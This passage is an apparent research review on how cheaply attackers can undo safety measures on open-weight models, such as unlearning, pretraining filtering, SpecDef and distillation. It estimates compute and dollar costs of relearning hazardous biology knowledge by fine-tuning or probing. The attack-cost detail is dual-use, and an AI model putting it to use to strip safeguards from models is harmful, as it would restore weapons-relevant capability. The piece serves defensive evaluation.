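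The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, can matter more than any of these. A rate that is too low hardly changes the model, so the unlearning looks durable, while one that is too high wrecks the model. An attacker can try several rates and keep the best result, so a fair test has to include several rates and report the best result for the attacker.

A common rule of thumb converts steps into computation:

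$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, which is steps times examples per step times tokens per example. The factor is six because, for each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. Dividing $C$ by the speed a chip achieves in practice gives the time, and multiplying the time by the chip's hourly price gives the cost.

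### Ten defences and five learning rates

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, applies this kind of test to ten earlier defences. The team used models that other researchers had already treated and published. They split WMDP-Bio into 1,020 questions for training and 255 for scoring. They trained on six questions per step for at most 510 steps, or three passes through the training questions. They stopped a run early if the model scored above 60% or became much worse at predicting ordinary text. They tried five learning rates and repeated each run three times.

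The table gives results for six of the methods and for a model that never went through unlearning. Each entry is the average number of steps, with the average final score in brackets. An entry of 510 means the runs used all their steps.

| Model | Starting score | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.482 | 93 (0.607) | 20 (0.629) | 10 (0.609) |
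| ELM | 0.204 | 120 (0.607) | 23 (0.621) | 20 (0.671) |
| RMU | 0.259 | 510 (0.558) | 30 (0.634) | 23 (0.651) |
| NPO | 0.282 | 510 (0.506) | 40 (0.616) | 46 (0.631) |
| NPO-SAM | 0.275 | 510 (0.456) | 43 (0.626) | 63 (0.651) |
| GradDiff | 0.227 | 510 (0.444) | 70 (0.616) | 50 (0.624) |
| TAR | 0.290 | 510 (0.307) | 66 (0.638) | 66 (0.618) |

Li and colleagues proposed RMU alongside the WMDP benchmark. NPO trains a model to treat the forget data as answers to avoid, and NPO-SAM is a version meant to withstand small changes to the weights. TAR was designed to resist tampering.

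At the lowest learning rate, the model treated with TAR scores 0.307 after 510 steps, barely above where it started. At ten times that rate, it reaches 0.638 in about 66 steps. RMU, NPO, NPO-SAM and GradDiff also stay below the target at the lowest rate and pass it within about 70 steps at the two higher rates in the table. Testing only the lowest rate could therefore have led a researcher to report that most of these methods work.

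Even these small step counts overstate the work unlearning adds. The model without unlearning also needed 10 to 20 steps at the higher rates, because it started at 0.482 and the target was above 0.60. Subtracting those steps leaves 10 to 13 for RMU and about 50 for TAR. These figures are rough, because a model can regain old knowledge and learn new material in the same step, and because the researchers seem to have checked scores only every ten steps.

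Thirty steps at six questions each come to 180 questions. If each question takes up 512 tokens, a generous estimate for multiple choice, the model trains on about 92,000 tokens, and the formula gives $4.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or 0.0044 exaFLOPs. At 150 trillion operations a second, a plausible speed for an A100, one of the chip types the team used, this takes about 29 seconds. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it costs less than two cents.

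An attacker who doesn't know which learning rate to use can try all five. Running all 510 steps three times at each rate would cost a little over $4 on the same assumptions. These estimates exclude the attacker's own time and the time the chip spends loading and scoring the model.

Rosati and colleagues also measured how many steps it takes to undo refusal training, using a different dataset. A model of the same size started giving harmful answers to most of the test questions after 63 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and after 40 steps at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The comparison is loose because the two experiments have different targets, but most of the unlearned models in the table recovered at least as quickly at $10^{-5}$. This weakens the argument that unlearning improves on refusal training for open-weight models.

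### Making the training itself slower

A developer could try to make a model hard to train instead of removing knowledge from it. Rosati and colleagues built such a defence, SpecDef, which rescales some of the model's weights and adds others to compensate, so that the outputs stay the same but training becomes unstable. When they tried to restore WMDP-Bio knowledge with SpecDef at strong enough settings, the model broke at every learning rate they tried. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is much of the reason people want open weights.

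They then proved that if a defence works only by slowing training down, an attacker who understands it can restore the original speed by making the model larger, and the resources needed grow in proportion to the model's size. Let $M$ be the largest factor by which any layer of the defended model can stretch its input. The defender wants $M$ to be huge, but an attacker who accepts a model about $k$ times larger can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$. If $M$ is a million, doubling the model's size reduces it to a thousand, and tripling the size reduces it to a hundred.

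They tested this on a small model whose refusals they had protected with SpecDef in every layer. When the defence multiplied its chosen values by 100,000, undoing it required a model about four times larger. When it multiplied them by 10 million, the model had to be about ten times larger, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A hundredfold increase in the defender's multiplier therefore made the attacker's model only two and a half times larger, whereas making a password slightly longer makes it much harder to guess.

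The theorem covers only defences that rely on slow training, so it doesn't show that all unlearning must fail. A method that really erased the knowledge would not need to slow training. Rosati and colleagues accept that slowing training can meaningfully hinder attackers with little computing power, though they expect it to do little against a state.

### What earlier experiments found

Łucki and colleagues found in 2024 that an attacker may not need any data on the removed subject. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, they fine-tuned a model treated with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples and recovered most of its hazardous capabilities. If unrelated text is enough, the data bottleneck that O'Brien and colleagues expect does not apply to unlearned models.

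Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran a cleaner version of this experiment on image classifiers. They made the models unlearn a chosen set of images, which lowered accuracy on those images to around 50%. They then fine-tuned the models only on images they had meant to keep, and accuracy on the unlearned images rose to nearly 100%. A control model trained from scratch without the chosen images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the unlearned models must still have contained most of the information that unlearning seemed to have removed.

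Language models are harder to check this way because retraining a large one from scratch is expensive. In 2024, Deeb and Roger instead retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on the rest. The facts included the dates of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise the results as recovery rates of more than 88%, even for the best unlearning methods then available.

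Qi and colleagues focused on how researchers test their own defences, and criticised the average over 28 attacks reported for TAR. Rosati and colleagues adopted some of their recommendations, such as shuffling the training data differently in each run, which makes a real difference. For GradDiff at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the average was 223 steps with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures fit two runs that reached the target in 80 steps and a third that used up all 510. An experimenter who did only the third run would have thought the defence held.

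### The best claims from 2026

Two teams have proposed the same explanation for why unlearning is easy to undo. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. The directions with the most variation carry broad content, such as common English words and general terms like "virus", while specialised facts show up more in the others. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) found that ordinary unlearning and an attacker's fine-tuning both make many of their changes along the broad directions. Such unlearning damages general abilities and is easy to reverse.

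Xiao and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the effect:

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

$R_k$ is the share of the unlearning along direction $k$ that the attacker has reversed after $T$ steps, $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the activations vary along that direction, and $c$ is a positive constant. If ten steps reverse 90% of the unlearning along one direction, the same reversal takes 1,000 steps along a direction with a hundredth of the variation. Both teams therefore try to confine unlearning to directions with little variation.

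A thousand steps would still cost only about 55 cents on the assumptions used earlier. But Xiao and colleagues argue that extra steps may not help the attacker much, because the weight changes from different training examples largely cancel out along these directions. If that is right, the new methods do more than slow training down.

MCU's developers tested the method with Deeb and Roger's procedure, which retrains a model on 80% of the facts and scores it on the other 20%. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the original model scored 57.6%. A model treated with RMU scored 28.7% after unlearning and 54.6% after retraining, an almost complete recovery. The developers' best combination of techniques scored 25.9% after unlearning and only 31.6% after retraining, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

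That is a large improvement, but little of it comes from MCU. The combination included an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang, and the score after the attack was already 37.2% without MCU. Adding MCU to plain RMU reduced the score only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Xiao and colleagues report similar biology results for RMU, where the score after the attack was 49.8% without MCU and 48.7% with it, compared with 64.0% for the original model.

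Sondej and colleagues tested their method, RepSelect, against stronger attacks than most inventors use on their own methods. They let the attacker train the model for ten passes over text on the removed subject, kept the attacker's best result, and scored the model on separate questions. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked did no better than one using ordinary fine-tuning. Across three models and five datasets, the drop from the original probability of correct answers that remained after the attack was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best rival method.

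The multiple is less impressive than it sounds, because a modest result can be many times larger than that of a method that barely removed anything. Every method had to stop unlearning once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. In the biology test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers say that "only RepSelect achieves meaningful unlearning" within that limit. The limit is reasonable, since unlearning shouldn't badly damage the model, but the multiple doesn't show how many steps an attacker would need to get the knowledge back.

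Other recent claims rest on weaker attacks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a defence to NPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. After retraining on 60 examples, the defended model answered 36% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with 63% for a model with NPO alone. Sixty examples is a small attack. In experiments by Rosati and colleagues, a model treated with TAR recovered after retraining on nearly 400.

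*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that its addition to unlearning methods reduced recovery of the removed knowledge for every method tested, with a small loss of other knowledge. It covers harmless fine-tuning as well as deliberate attacks, which is useful because customers often fine-tune models for ordinary reasons and may restore the removed knowledge by accident.

According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, NPO-SAM's inventors reported that it was as robust as TAR and far quicker to apply. The table above roughly supports the robustness claim at the highest learning rate, where NPO-SAM took 63 steps to undo and TAR took 66. But NPO-SAM is still a weak defence, because an attacker could undo either one for about four cents at the assumed prices.

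Rosati and colleagues tested only defences whose inventors had published a model, so they left out the earlier technique by Sondej and Yang. The best evidence for durable unlearning therefore comes mostly from the inventors' own tests. Those tests are better than the ones behind many older claims, and I would not be surprised if some of the improvement is real.

### When the attack is too weak

Testing only one attack will probably underestimate how much an attacker can recover. *BLADE* (2026) tests its unlearning method with one pass over the removed data, using one learning rate and one random seed. Even this attack weakened both BLADE and its main rival. Such a test can show that a method is weak, but a method may pass only because the settings happened to favor it.

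The choice of training algorithm can mislead in the same way. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) bases its defence on a theory of plain gradient descent, which developers seldom use to train modern models. When its researchers attacked an image generator with Adam, a widely used alternative, the defended model was about as vulnerable as models treated with existing methods. They list this as a limitation. An attacker would have no reason to use plain gradient descent, because it is slower.

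Some benchmarks also make the problem too easy. In these, researchers fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to remove them. Sondej and colleagues avoided such benchmarks because unlearning methods may look more robust on recently added facts than on knowledge from the original training, which is the kind that matters for weapons.

### When the score is too generous

Multiple-choice scores can make recovery look more complete than it is. A model that learns from 180 practice questions to favour the longest answer could gain 20 points on WMDP-Bio without recovering any biology. The model without unlearning may have learned something like this. Its score rose from 0.482 to more than 0.60 in 10 to 20 steps, which is very little training for learning new virology.

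In a small 2026 replication, the experimenter altered the internal activations of two unlearned models so that many of their wrong answers became right, then had the models explain their choices. Only 40 to 47% of the recovered answers came with reasoning that supported them. The other explanations contradicted the answer, made no sense or offered no support for it.

That doesn't mean more than half of the recovery was fake, because only 60 to 63% of the same models' explanations held up even when the models had been right all along. Unlearning had probably damaged their reasoning in general. The samples were also small. The experimenter saw a similar pattern after fine-tuning, but checked it less carefully.

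Damage to the model can also distort the starting score. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. RMU left perplexity unchanged on ordinary text but multiplied it by about 10,000 on the removed subject and by about 100 on related material the model was supposed to keep. Such a model may do badly on a biology test partly because it can no longer process biological text properly. A few steps of fine-tuning could repair that ability without restoring every fact.

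A low score before an attack is a poor sign that unlearning will last. Sondej and colleagues found that longer unlearning runs removed more at first but held up worse under attack. In a results table from Rosati and colleagues, ELM had the lowest starting score but recovered fastest of the unlearned models.

Someone planning an attack needs coherent answers to open questions, which may take more retraining than passing a multiple-choice test. But even 3,000 steps, a hundred times as many as in the 30-step example, would cost less than $2 in chip time. For the methods in the table, any meaningful barrier would have to come from the skill required or, if unrelated text is not enough, the difficulty of finding good data.

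## How much work it takes to restore knowledge filtered out before training

In the few published experiments, restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out before training costs tens of dollars in computing, or perhaps $200 by one estimate. Undoing most unlearning costs a few cents. The figures for filtering are less certain because testing a filter properly requires training models from scratch, which few teams can afford. The largest model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters.

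### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The main evidence on language models is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues released in August 2025 and published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They built their filter from the WMDP-Bio forget data, a collection of 24,453 biology papers. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from the papers. The first stage of the filter flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. In a test on labelled documents, this stage caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The second stage was a small classifier that checked the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones.

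O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of selected, science-heavy text. Their "strong" filter removed every suspect document, about 8% of the web text and 9% of the selected text. Their "weak" filter treated the web text the same way but used the classifier on the selected text, removing about 5% of it. They also trained a third model without a filter for comparison.

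The filters worked, though how well depends on the test. These are the scores before any attack on the two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A model that guessed would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Questions that resist guessing | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
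| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Both filtered models do about as well as guessing when they can't compare the answer options. On the multiple-choice version, they keep at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of that margin may come from skill at multiple choice, and some may come from biology the models learned from documents the filter let through.

The attack consisted of two passes over the forget data, or 305 million tokens in roughly 10,000 steps. The longest earlier attack in the team's survey of comparable work lasted 3,000 steps. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as well as models protected by Circuit Breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles activations when the model processes harmful text.

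This attacker had unusually good data. The forget data includes the papers the test questions came from, and the filter's list of terms came from the same collection. A real attacker would probably do worse with the same number of tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran the attack with Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers. The filtered models' scores on the biology test did not improve, but Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working. An attacker therefore probably needs relevant documents to restore the knowledge a filtered language model lacks, whereas a handful of unrelated examples can be enough to undo unlearning.

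The team acknowledges the experiment's limits. The models were not trained to follow instructions, and they are weaker than other open models of their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test. Other attacks may work better than the ones the team tried. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt.

Filtering may protect only against precise knowledge. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn a tendency such as rudeness from almost any text, because it doesn't depend on particular facts, whereas specialised scientific facts appear in a small share of documents.

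### What 10,000 steps cost

Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs, by the rule of thumb used for unlearning. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100, a common AI chip, runs at 34% of its maximum speed and rents for $4 an hour. At that speed and price, the attack takes a little over ten hours and costs about $42.

The two published cost estimates are $50, from Maiwald and colleagues, and $200, from *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. They probably differ because of an ambiguous sentence by O'Brien and colleagues, who describe four fine-tuning runs and then say that "these attacks" took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the time for all four runs and put a single full run at about 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. If 34 chip-hours is the time for one run, the cost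 is $170 at the same price and about $200 at $6 an hour.

The lower estimate looks more likely. Finishing four runs in 34 chip-hours would mean that the chips worked at around 40% of their maximum speed, which is normal for this kind of work, whereas finishing only one would put them at about 10%.

A more serious problem with both estimates is that the 10,000 steps are the length of the attack, not a measured point of recovery. Maiwald and colleagues treat them as the training needed to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues present them as an amount their models withstood. If the models had not fully recovered by the end, recovery by this method costs more than $50. A better method might cost less, so $50 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an attacker would pay.

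The attack costs less than a thousandth as much as training one of the team's models from scratch. Each model took about 15,600 chip-hours to train, or roughly $62,000 at $4 an hour.

The 12.6 exaFLOPs is almost 3,000 times the 0.0044 exaFLOPs in the earlier example of undoing RMU, but that ratio overstates how much stronger filtering is. In the RMU example, Rosati and colleagues trained on questions in the same format as the test, which is an efficient way to raise a score, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on whole papers. O'Brien and colleagues also tested both kinds of safeguard against the same attack, and this fairer comparison supports a factor of more than ten.

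### Viral proteins left out of training

Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, directly measured the point at which their protein language models recovered the filtered knowledge. A protein is a chain of amino acids that biologists write as a string of letters. During training, the model is given strings with some letters hidden and learns to fill them in. A model that does this well can also help predict how a mutation will affect a protein.

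Developers already filter the training data of biological models. They left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, out of the data for the genome model Evo 2, and a large set of viral proteins out of the data for the protein model ESM3-open. To test how well such filters last, Maiwald and colleagues trained their own models on filtered and unfiltered data, using the design of the existing ESM-2 family.

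They defined six tiers of viral proteins, each contained in the one before:

- **Tier 0:** proteins from all viruses, plus close relatives of those proteins in other organisms
- **Tier 1:** proteins from all viruses
- **Tier 2:** proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes
- **Tier 3:** proteins from viruses that infect humans
- **Tier 4:** proteins from pathogens of concern
- **Tier 5:** proteins from influenza A

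The team trained filtered models for tiers 0 to 3 and used the narrower groups only for testing. Tier 0 removes 4.8% of the roughly 50 million sequences in the training data, and tier 3 removes 0.11%. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At 3 billion, the team trained only the unfiltered, tier-0 and tier-1 versions. They trained every model for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens.

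#### What the filter removed

Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, especially the larger models, and barely changed their performance on other proteins. With tier 1 removed, the smallest model assigned the correct hidden amino acid in a viral protein about 0.6% less probability, on a geometric average, than an unfiltered model of the same size. For the largest model, the difference was about 16%. The gap widens because filtered models improve at viral proteins more slowly than unfiltered ones as they get larger.

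The same thing happened when the team compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

The effect behind these averages is uneven across viral families. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses account for more than three-quarters of the added error in filling in viral proteins. They are also the only family for which the team could be confident that predictions about mutations got worse. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses and much weaker on other families, so a filter had less knowledge of those other families to remove. ESM-2 models are poor at viral proteins compared with some other protein models, and a filter might remove more from a better model.

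The broader tier 0 filter removed 42 times as many sequences as tier 3, but in models with 650 million parameters, the added error on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large.

#### What it took to bring it back

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. They counted a model as recovered when it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. They usually checked every 500 steps, so each result is a range between two checks. Restoring a 3-billion-parameter model's ability to fill in hidden amino acids took the most compute, at 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, or 12 to 20 hours on one H100 ($47 to $79). Recovering the same model's predictions about mutations took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or about $16 to $23 at the same rates.

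Even these low figures may overstate the barrier for the proteins that matter most. The highest figures come from a test group of unclassified viruses and phages (viruses that infect bacteria). At 650 million parameters, restoring knowledge of that group took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for the pathogens of concern.

Fine-tuning made the 650-million-parameter models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gap it closed on viral proteins. The recovered model was otherwise hard to distinguish from one trained on unfiltered data, and the two performed equally well after further training on laboratory data.

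Harmless training also restored some of the ability, unlike in *Deep Ignorance*. Training the filtered 3-billion-parameter model to predict mutations on non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of its gap with the original unfiltered model on viral proteins. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two shrank by only about a fifth. Much of the gain was therefore general skill at the task.

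The estimates leave out the work of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues think this is reasonable for proteins but may not be for other kinds of data. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the variation. They also stopped at 150,000 training steps, while ESM-2's developers used 500,000. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing, so longer training would probably have increased it. They tried only one kind of attack, so another kind might take less work.

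### Whether larger models cost more to restore

If recovery gets expensive quickly as models grow, filtering could be a serious obstacle for the largest ones even though it is a weak one today. Maiwald and colleagues provide the best measurements so far. The table covers their tier-0 models. The token counts are calculated from the steps between which each model recovered, and the dollar figures for the two smaller models use the team's own conversion.

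| Parameters | Recovery (exaFLOPs) | Computing cost | Fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | 0.26–0.39 billion |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.92–1.05 billion |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 0.79–1.31 billion |

The two smallest models, with 8 and 35 million parameters, had already recovered by the first check, at a cost below 0.04 exaFLOPs.

A common way to summarise such a trend is a power law, in which the cost $C$ grows with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^a$. Two measurements are enough to calculate the exponent:

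$$a = \frac{\ln(C_2/C_1)}{\ln(N_2/N_1)}$$

Maiwald and colleagues don't calculate an exponent, so the values here come from simple arithmetic on their intervals. The geometric midpoints of those intervals are about 0.36, 4.3 and 18.3 exaFLOPs. From the smallest of the three models to the largest, the exponent is about 1.3, so recovery takes about two and a half times as much compute when model size doubles. But the exponent falls from about 1.7 between 150 and 650 million parameters to only about 0.9 between 650 million and 3 billion.

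Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to model size, so the exponent would be about 1 if every model needed the same number of tokens to recover. Only a higher exponent shows that larger models need more data. The token counts in the table clearly increase from 150 to 650 million parameters, but the intervals for the 650-million and 3-billion-parameter models overlap, so the larger of these two may have needed no more data than the smaller.

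The result is somewhat different for predictions about mutations, where the exponent between the two largest models is about 1.3. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that larger models need more tokens. They may be right, but the results for their largest model make this uncertain.

Three data points, each from a single training run, can't support much of a forecast. For a model with 300 billion parameters, a hundred times the size of the largest one tested, extrapolating from $60 gives a cost of $6,000 with an exponent of 1 and about $24,000 with an exponent of 1.3. The lowest and highest exponents that the intervals allow give a range from under $2,000 to over $50,000. A small group could easily afford the low end, but a cost of over $50,000 might deter many people.

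There is also little reason to expect the same curve for text. The whole attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter language models took about 12.6 exaFLOPs, less than restoring a protein model half their size.

#### A result that seems to point the other way

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied text models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. Larger models needed less of this fine-tuning as a proportion of the computation used to train them. Maiwald and colleagues say their result is contrary to this, because the proportion grew with model size in their experiment.

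The two results may be easier to reconcile than that suggests. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data. Developers of text models usually give larger models more data, so the computation needed for the original training rises much faster than the model's size. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text, the original training takes 100 times as much computation. If the computation needed for recovery grows with model size to the power of 1.3, the attacker needs 20 times as much, but recovery as a share of the original training falls to a fifth of what it was.

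Recovery can therefore cost more even as its share of the training cost falls. The attacker has to pay the dollar cost of recovery, however much the developer spent on training. The share matters only for judging how much cheaper it is to restore the model than to train a new one.

### Finer filters and suppression during training

A filter that drops whole documents also drops the harmless text in them, and it may miss a dangerous paragraph in a document that looks harmless overall. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens as well. One version leaves the unwanted tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, and another removes them.

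Token removal held up best. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring a model treated with the unlearning method RMU took the fewest fine-tuning tokens. Restoring the filtered models took more:

- 1.5 times as many after document filtering
- 3 times as many when the unwanted tokens stayed in the text but the model did not learn to predict them
- 13 times as many after token removal

Rathi and Radford found that, at this size, their best filter took one order of magnitude more computation to undo than safeguards added after training, while ordinary document filtering took almost no more. The figure for document filtering is surprisingly low, since Maiwald and colleagues cite this study and *Deep Ignorance* as showing that filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more computation to undo than those safeguards.

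Part of the explanation may be that they counted the tokens it took to match an unfiltered model completely. After RMU, the model's errors on medical text fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually. An attacker who would settle for most of the lost ability could therefore get it much sooner from the RMU model, even if both kinds of model need a similar number of tokens to recover fully. The choice of subject may also matter, since medicine is far broader than the specialised biology in WMDP-Bio.

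Rathi and Radford found that RMU's resistance weakened faster than filtering's as models got larger, so filtering's advantage should grow with model size. However, the largest model they tested, at 1.8 billion parameters, is still small.

*DETER* (2026) goes further than filtering by suppressing knowledge during training, applying the suppression to only some of the medical documents in the training data. Restoring the knowledge took substantially more fine-tuning than it did after document filtering, token filtering or RMU, with little change in general performance. The advantage over token filtering grew sharply at 521 million parameters.

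If this result holds up in larger models, absent knowledge may not be the hardest kind to restore. A model that never saw a subject starts from general knowledge and can learn the rest at a normal pace. Suppression during training seems to make a model learn the subject more slowly than a filtered model does. But the barrier is still low in absolute terms. The two largest models in *DETER* caught up with an unfiltered model after an attack that used well under 0.08% as much training as the original run.

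O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the last stage of training, hoping that this would make a model harder to retrain than if it simply lacked the knowledge. It made little difference to the attack and in many cases raised the models' scores on the biology test. The team suspects that the models still learned enough biological vocabulary from the false papers to make better guesses.

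### Keeping the knowledge in a separable part

Another approach is to let the model learn the dangerous subject but confine the knowledge to a small set of its parameters, which the developer deletes before release. One training run can then produce both a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else, whereas filtering would require the developer to train a second model.

The most recent work of this kind is *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), by Roland and colleagues. According to Maiwald and colleagues, it covers language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and reports that removal hurts performance on the chosen subject more in larger models. This matches the pattern in protein models. The finding doesn't show how much work an attacker would need to restore the knowledge, since a larger loss could still be easy to reverse.

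The developer also has to decide before training begins which knowledge to separate, as with filtering. This is a drawback when nobody knows which knowledge will turn out to be dangerous.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation avoids that problem, because the developer can make a model unlearn a subject after training and then distil the result. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean, a model that had once learned the language relearned it quickly, even after being trained to copy a model that knew only English. A model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

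Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise. They unlearned the subject, damaged the weights with random noise, and repaired the model by distillation. More noise made the repair longer and relearning slower, so a developer can get more resistance by spending more on the repair. The compromise helped on WMDP with a model of about 2 billion parameters, but the team struggled to restore the model's general abilities.

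Distillation also depends on how well the initial unlearning worked. In one trial, the team made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and then distilled it into a new model. The new model relearned the skill easily. The team says this would not have happened if the data had been filtered. Knowledge can leak through the outputs of a model that seems to have lost it.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by one of the paper's authors, argues that training spreads any ability across weights that serve many other purposes, so an unlearning method that takes little compute can only hide the ability. The author thinks removal withstands a determined attacker only if the model never learned the subject, or if the developer damages the weights badly enough to destroy what it learned, though even heavy damage doesn't guarantee success.

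The argument is plausible and fits most of the results on unlearning, but the evidence for it comes from small models. The largest that Lee and colleagues tested had about 2 billion parameters, and their longest attacks lasted 500 steps. *Deep Ignorance* used larger models and an attack twenty times as long. Nobody seems to have published a dollar figure for restoring the removed knowledge to a distilled model large enough to be useful to an attacker.

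### Biological models that got around their filters

Two other studies of biological models cast doubt on filtering, but neither measures how much effort the filter added. Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viral genomes that its developers had left out of its training data. According to Maiwald and colleagues' summary, this improved some of the model's dual-use abilities, meaning those that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes. No unfiltered version of Evo 2 was available for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the model recovered all or only some of what it would have learned from those genomes.

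The other study introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests for open biological models. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, written by BioRiskEval's creators and published by Princeton CITP, reports that both fine-tuning and probing can get around data filtering. Probing means training a small separate program to read information from a model's internal activations, without changing the model. Probing matters for cost estimates because a probe is usually much cheaper to train than the model itself.

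Probing can succeed even after careful filtering, since what a model learns from permitted data often applies to excluded data too. Maiwald and colleagues saw some of this in their own models when they trained a probe on 20 non-viral proteins to predict which parts of a protein touch each other when it folds. On viral proteins, the probe's precision was only 2.8 percentage points lower with the largest tier-1 model than with the unfiltered one. An attacker may not need to restore the model for a task like this.

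### The costs compared

The table summarizes the main results, with unlearning as a baseline. The dollar figures cover only computing, not data, skill or failed attempts.

| Safeguard | Model size | Recovery cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 8 billion | About 30 steps; under 2 cents | Rosati and colleagues, converted to dollars |
| Document filtering, biology text | 6.9 billion | About $50 for a 10,000-step attack; point of recovery not established | O'Brien and colleagues; price from Maiwald and colleagues |
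| The same filtering, higher estimate | 6.9 billion | About $200 | *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* |
| Filtering of viral proteins | 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs; $1–1.50 | Maiwald and colleagues, converted to dollars |
| Filtering of viral proteins | 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs; $14–15 | Maiwald and colleagues, converted to dollars |
| Filtering of viral proteins | 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs; $47–79 | Maiwald and colleagues |
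| Document filtering, medical text | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times the tokens needed after RMU | Rathi and Radford |
| Token removal, medical text | 1.8 billion | 13 times the tokens needed after RMU | Rathi and Radford |
| Suppression during training | Two largest models tested | Less than 0.08% of the original training | *DETER* |
| Distillation of an unlearned model | Up to about 2 billion | Slower than after unlearning alone; no dollar figure | Lee and colleagues |

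## Who has to do the work, and how long it stays costly

Most published recovery costs cover only the rental of chips. An attacker also has to know how to fine-tune a model, find and prepare suitable data, and check that the result is correct, perhaps without the expertise to judge it. The published figures come from experts who already had their data. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, used a public protein database in which the viral entries were already labelled.

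These other costs could be much larger than the cost of computing. The earlier fine-tuning of Evo 2 by Black and colleagues took an expert several weeks. If three weeks of such work costs $6,000 (an assumed figure), that is more than 70 times the largest computing bill in the protein experiments. Most of the barrier would then be skill, so it would be much lower if a coding agent could supply that skill. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs and can work through a long task with little supervision.

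### A weekend with a coding agent

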